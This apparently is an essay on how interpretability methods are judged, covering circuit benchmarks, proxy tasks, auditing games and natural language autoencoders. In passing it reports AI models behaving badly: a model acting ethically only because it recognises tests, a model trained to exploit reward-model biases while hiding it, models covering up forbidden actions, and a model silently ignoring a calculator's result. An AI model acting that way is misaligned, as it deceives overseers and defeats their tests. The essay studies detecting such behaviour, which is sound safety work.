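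In the competition, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search and raised the continent score for Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues' results on untrained networks make that warning hard to dismiss, and we can't tell from the leaderboard score which of the two happened.

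### A ranking of methods does not certify an explanation

All these scores are averages over prompts, and usually over several models or tasks, so someone who uses the best method to explain one behaviour in one model still has to check whether that explanation is right.

The averages can hide large failures. The team that did well on CMD had scores of 0.08 or less on eight of the nine combinations of model and task that it entered. On the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, it scored 0.45, while plain EAP scored 0.09. A researcher who chose the method for its record and applied it to that case would have got much worse circuits than an older method gives, with no warning from the ranking. (The test set for this task has only 50 questions, so some of the difference may be noise.)

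A method can score well on a planted circuit and still make many errors. On the benchmark's InterpBench network, the best method Arad and colleagues list had an AUROC of 0.81 for ranking true connections above false ones. In a network with 50 true connections and 950 false ones, that score would mean that the average true connection ranks below about 180 false ones.

A method's track record is still useful evidence, but it applies to a new network only if that network resembles the ones the method was tested on. To judge an explanation this way, we would need to know how often the method's *whole* answer is right on networks like the one we are studying, and leaderboards don't measure that. In 2026, BlackboxNLP instead invited researchers to re-examine individual published results, for example by adding stronger baselines or trying other models. This comes closer to certifying an explanation,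 but someone still has to study each result.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This is plausible for methods that make real interventions, but less convincing for gradient-based methods, because the networks' small gradients may be a side effect of how the team trained them.

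Success on planted networks is harder to extrapolate to language models than failure is. Each planted network runs a single algorithm, while a language model runs many at once. Planted networks also lack some of the features that make real circuits difficult. For example, GPT-2 Small has several backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disturbs the circuit. Training would penalise a planted network for having such heads, because they would prevent the swaps from having their intended effect.

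The benchmark's results suggest that rankings of methods on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones. On the InterpBench network, plain EAP with mean replacements scored 0.78 and EAP-IG scored 0.71, but EAP-IG had the better CMD on ten of the 11 natural combinations of model and task. This evidence is limited because it includes only one planted network and the two methods used different replacement values. The measures also differ, since the planted network tests whether a method finds the right connections and CMD tests only faithfulness. The reversal could mean that planted circuits are a poor guide to natural ones, or that faithfulness doesn't reliably show whether a method has found the right connections.

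Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, offer more encouraging evidence. They gave AI agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked them to explain what each component does. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. They then tested a circuit that Llama-3-8B had learned naturally for adding three numbers. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of its 10 components correctly. But this is a single circuit, and the agent may have reproduced an earlier published analysis of it from its training data.

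### What the benchmark counts as an explanation

In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Their benchmark reflects the view that interpretability should locate mechanisms and concepts and confirm them by intervention. The circuit track therefore gives no credit for saying what a component does. The other track does test roles, but only for variables that the organisers have specified. A compact proof or a new concept that changed how people understand a model would score nothing on either track.

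Even within the circuit track, the weight given to different circuit sizes affects which method wins. Both metrics give circuits that keep 1% to 2% of the network the same weight as those that keep 50% to 51%, although the smaller ones are far more useful as explanations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give more weight to small circuits and add two measures. *Kill* is the share of the behaviour that disappears when we disable the circuit, and *net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. If disabling a circuit removes 90% of the model's ability to identify indirect objects but also an average of 30% of its performance on other tasks, kill is 0.9 and net is 0.6. Their method did better than the other attribution methods on both kill and net, though they designed the method and the measures together.

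They also show that "the most important component" is ambiguous. When they patched the name movers in GPT-2 and let the rest of the network react, the effect was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers. When they held varying sets of later components at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The second ranking is better for explaining how the intact model finds the name, while the first is more relevant to someone who plans to remove a component and needs to know what the damaged model will do. Benchmark designers have to choose between these measures before anyone enters, and counting how many auditors find a flaw planted in a model would be yet another measure.

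## Judging an explanation by what it lets people do

Counting successful audits would measure whether an explanation helps someone do a job. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues that all research in the field should face this kind of test. The team includes Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, whose long experience with the older approach includes work on modular addition, the ACDC search and the permutation networks. One of the creators of causal scrubbing had already reached a similar view after finding the method's scores hard to interpret.

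### Proxy tasks

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive safely. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, because AGI doesn't exist yet. The post therefore recommends choosing a nearer goal, a "North Star", and then a *proxy task*, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is suitable if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

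In the post's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey used two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted this direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this simple vector.

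Subtracting a vector may damage the model, and that damage could account for some of the 8%. Google DeepMind concedes that the hard part of this task is showing that the behaviour depends on awareness of the test and is not a side effect. To rule out side effects, researchers need a control, such as subtracting a random vector of the same size.

The other main piece of evidence comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Newer designs improved this score, but the team could not say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The autoencoders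 also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good for finding things nobody had been looking for, such as a model's internal distinction between entities it has facts about and entities it does not. The team cut back its work on autoencoders, and doubts that it could have made this decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

Full reverse-engineering still looked far off. Networks seem to represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons (superposition), and backup components make ablation results unreliable. Models also increasingly work as agents that take many steps and use tools, so there is more computation to explain. The post treats ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and proposes judging it by the same practical results as everything else.

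One of these obstacles may be smaller than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata's working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If the neurons in language models are as easy to interpret, DeepMind's pessimism was premature. But the permutation networks showed that understanding individual neurons is not enough.

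### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

On December 3, 2026, a year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the old agenda as a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This is no longer the team's main focus. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring models for unverbalized misalignment and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

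The team no longer prioritises complete mechanistic explanation, but it still studies why models behave as they do. It continues its basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training, and has added research that describes their thinking at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

DeepMind's reasons include disappointment with earlier work, whereas Lindsey stresses new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have to look at activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. These are good reasons to want interpretability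 tools soon, but they don't help us judge whether a tool works.

### How an auditing game works

An auditing game is one way to find out. The organisers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to discover it. If only some auditors have a particular tool, the difference in success rates between the two groups measures what the tool contributes. The organisers know the right answer, as they do with planted circuits, but here it is a motive or a habit instead of a list of components, so the game can use a full-sized chat model.

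Marks and colleagues built the best-studied example in 2025, and other researchers then tried to extract the model's hidden goal. The current version of the game uses a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. Its flaw concerns reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training. The organisers planted it in two stages:

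1. They trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Others are dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

An auditor can easily notice odd behaviour, such as chocolate in an omelette. To win, the auditor has to find the common cause, which is that the model knows about errors in reward models and exploits them.

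Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents do the auditing. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the successful autoencoder may have mainly been a complicated way to search the training data for passages that reveal the flaw. In a real audit, such passages might be very rare or absent.

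### Training a model to describe activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are an attempt to do without the training data. Instead of listing features, as a sparse autoencoder does, an NLA describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training goes as follows:

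1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbaliser then writes explanations of new activations, with no summaries to imitate.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for explanations from which the reconstructor comes close to the original activation. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the explanations.

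The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation).

The first stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up. The summaries prevent this by starting the verbaliser off in ordinary English, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away. The auditing game matters because a reconstruction score can't establish that an NLA is useful.

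### What the auditing agents found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the game with various combinations of tools. They trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text, without the synthetic documents. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with the NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of audits, while those without the NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

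In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the explanations labelled the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases", and in separate tests a few even named the Oxford study. The benefit depended on what else the agents could use:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success rises from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
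| First stage only, including the synthetic documents | No benefit, because a plain search does well |
| Both stages | Success rises |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these settings. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

At these rates, a single audit with the NLA still misses the cause about six times out of seven. If audits succeed or fail independently, ten of them would find the cause at least once in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with at most 26% for agents without the NLA. Someone would then have to recognise the right report among the ten. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the same agents would report a hidden motive in a sound model.

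Another reason for caution is that the NLA read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. The result is good evidence that an NLA *can* extract a hidden motive from activations, but the 12% to 15% is probably too optimistic for a real audit of a flaw of this kind.

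### Useful without being true

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose and the explanations became more informative. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average.

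These checks work because anyone can compare the explanation with the text, but claims about the model's thinking can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes that NLAs fail as a source of understanding and as a practical tool, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation and the explanation may be invented. It argues that researchers have to choose between understanding networks and improving a metric, because in practice improving the metric becomes the goal.

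That conclusion is too strong when someone can check the result by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations kept describing the user as a native speaker of that language, well before the model switched. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. Those examples can be checked without relying on the explanations, so it hardly matters here whether the explanations were true.

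It matters a great deal when the explanation is the final evidence, as it would be for a monitor that looks for thoughts a model does not express. This practical tool therefore needed a test of faithfulness, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the content of some explanations by intervention. They replaced the rabbit in an explanation with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation while it was writing the couplet. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

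Even a completely accurate NLA would not be a mechanistic explanation of the kind that circuits or compact proofs provide, because it describes what an activation contains at one point but not the algorithm that produced it. The same is true of the vector that restored the tests of Sonnet 4.5. Judging tools by whether they work may therefore favor some that explain very little.

### When a simpler method does as well

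An explanation gets no credit for a success that anyone could have had without it. DeepMind advises starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying something more complicated only if they fail. By this standard, the NLA is worth using when the agents have no training data, but not when they have the synthetic documents, which they could find almost at once by searching for "reward model". An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which is too many for monitoring a whole training run.

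The comparison can also depend on the agents' habits. Agents given both stages of the training data did worse than those given only the first, apparently because they expected the flaw to come from the second stage and searched mainly there. A tool tested with agents that search in the wrong place may look better than it is.

How well a tool works also depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons as practical tools, without any further training, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours and steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who tested only detection would have preferred the classifiers and missed that the neurons are useful in an audit.

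The choice of score matters even within one game. The NLA helped agents find the root cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they discovered, so if the organisers had counted behaviours instead, they would have concluded that it hardly helped.

### When success should carry over

A proxy task is useful only if success on it predicts success elsewhere. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports DeepMind's approach, says the approach's main risk is that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the weaker this link may become. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The post recommends continually looking for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and changing the task when this happens.

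Joshi and colleagues accept the pragmatic approach as a useful point of comparison, but argue that researchers need causal assumptions to work out when success on a proxy should generalise. They think researchers should state what quantity their method estimates, which interventions it relies on, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. Researchers can then examine whether the conclusion should still hold when conditions change.

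Suppose all the positive reviews in our data are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. A direction in the activations that separates the two groups might represent sentiment or topic, and we can't tell which by testing on this data. If it represents topic, using it to classify sentiment will fail on positive restaurant reviews. To find out which it represents, we need reviews that differ in sentiment but not in topic, so collecting more of the same kind would not help.

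The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 supports the claim that subtracting this vector changes the model's behaviour on these tests. To expect the same of a future model, we would again have to assume that it represents awareness of tests along a direction we can find, and that the two contrasting prompts differ in nothing else that affects its behaviour. To generalise from the auditing game, we would have to assume that the model can put the next flaw into words. The planted flaw came with a name and an invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be unable to put the trigger into words even if mechanistic methods can detect it.

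Defenders of proxy tasks can reply that faithfulness scores transfer no better. Joshi and colleagues' own examples of failure include a circuit that worked on its test set but was brittle on other data. Relying on a circuit's faithfulness score elsewhere therefore requires the same assumptions as relying on a proxy task. The score is also a proxy for understanding, and its connection to any practical goal is usually less clear than an auditing game's.

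This reply is fair about scores, but a correct explanation of the mechanism also shows what the behaviour depends on, and so where it should fail. Researchers used the sparse circuit for brackets to predict that long lists would mislead the model, which they could not have predicted from a success rate. DeepMind can accept this, because it counts a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about explanations that score well on faithfulness but have not yet led to a successful prediction or practical result.

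One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind leaves some room for curiosity, but recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period and then looking for a task that validates the result. Its own limit is two weeks, which would have been very little time for working out the permutation networks.

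### Where the expert judgement goes

Readers can see that 12% is better than 3% without knowing anything about activations. They can compare two tools, or compare using a tool with using none, without understanding how the tools work. The practical criterion therefore removes much of the burden that Chan and colleagues complained about.

Part of that burden moves to the design of the task. In the auditing game, another language model decided which reports won. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier grading instructions gave too little credit to auditors who found the cause in the model's activations instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them, and then kept the instructions fixed. The change was reasonable because the old instructions put NLAs at a disadvantage.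 But the clause affects the comparison behind the headline result, and readers need to understand the game quite well to decide whether the clause is fair.

A game still saves work, because experts can examine it once and then use it to test many tools, whereas each ad hoc test needs its own examination. This advantage may not last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper by Marks and colleagues. A later model trained on that paper might identify the flaw without any tool, and the organisers would then have to plant a new one.

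A tool's success rate, like its place on a leaderboard, does not guarantee that its next explanation is correct. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers tested this by tracing how individual features influenced the answer, rather than trusting the NLA's record. They found that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier result than on the calculator's.
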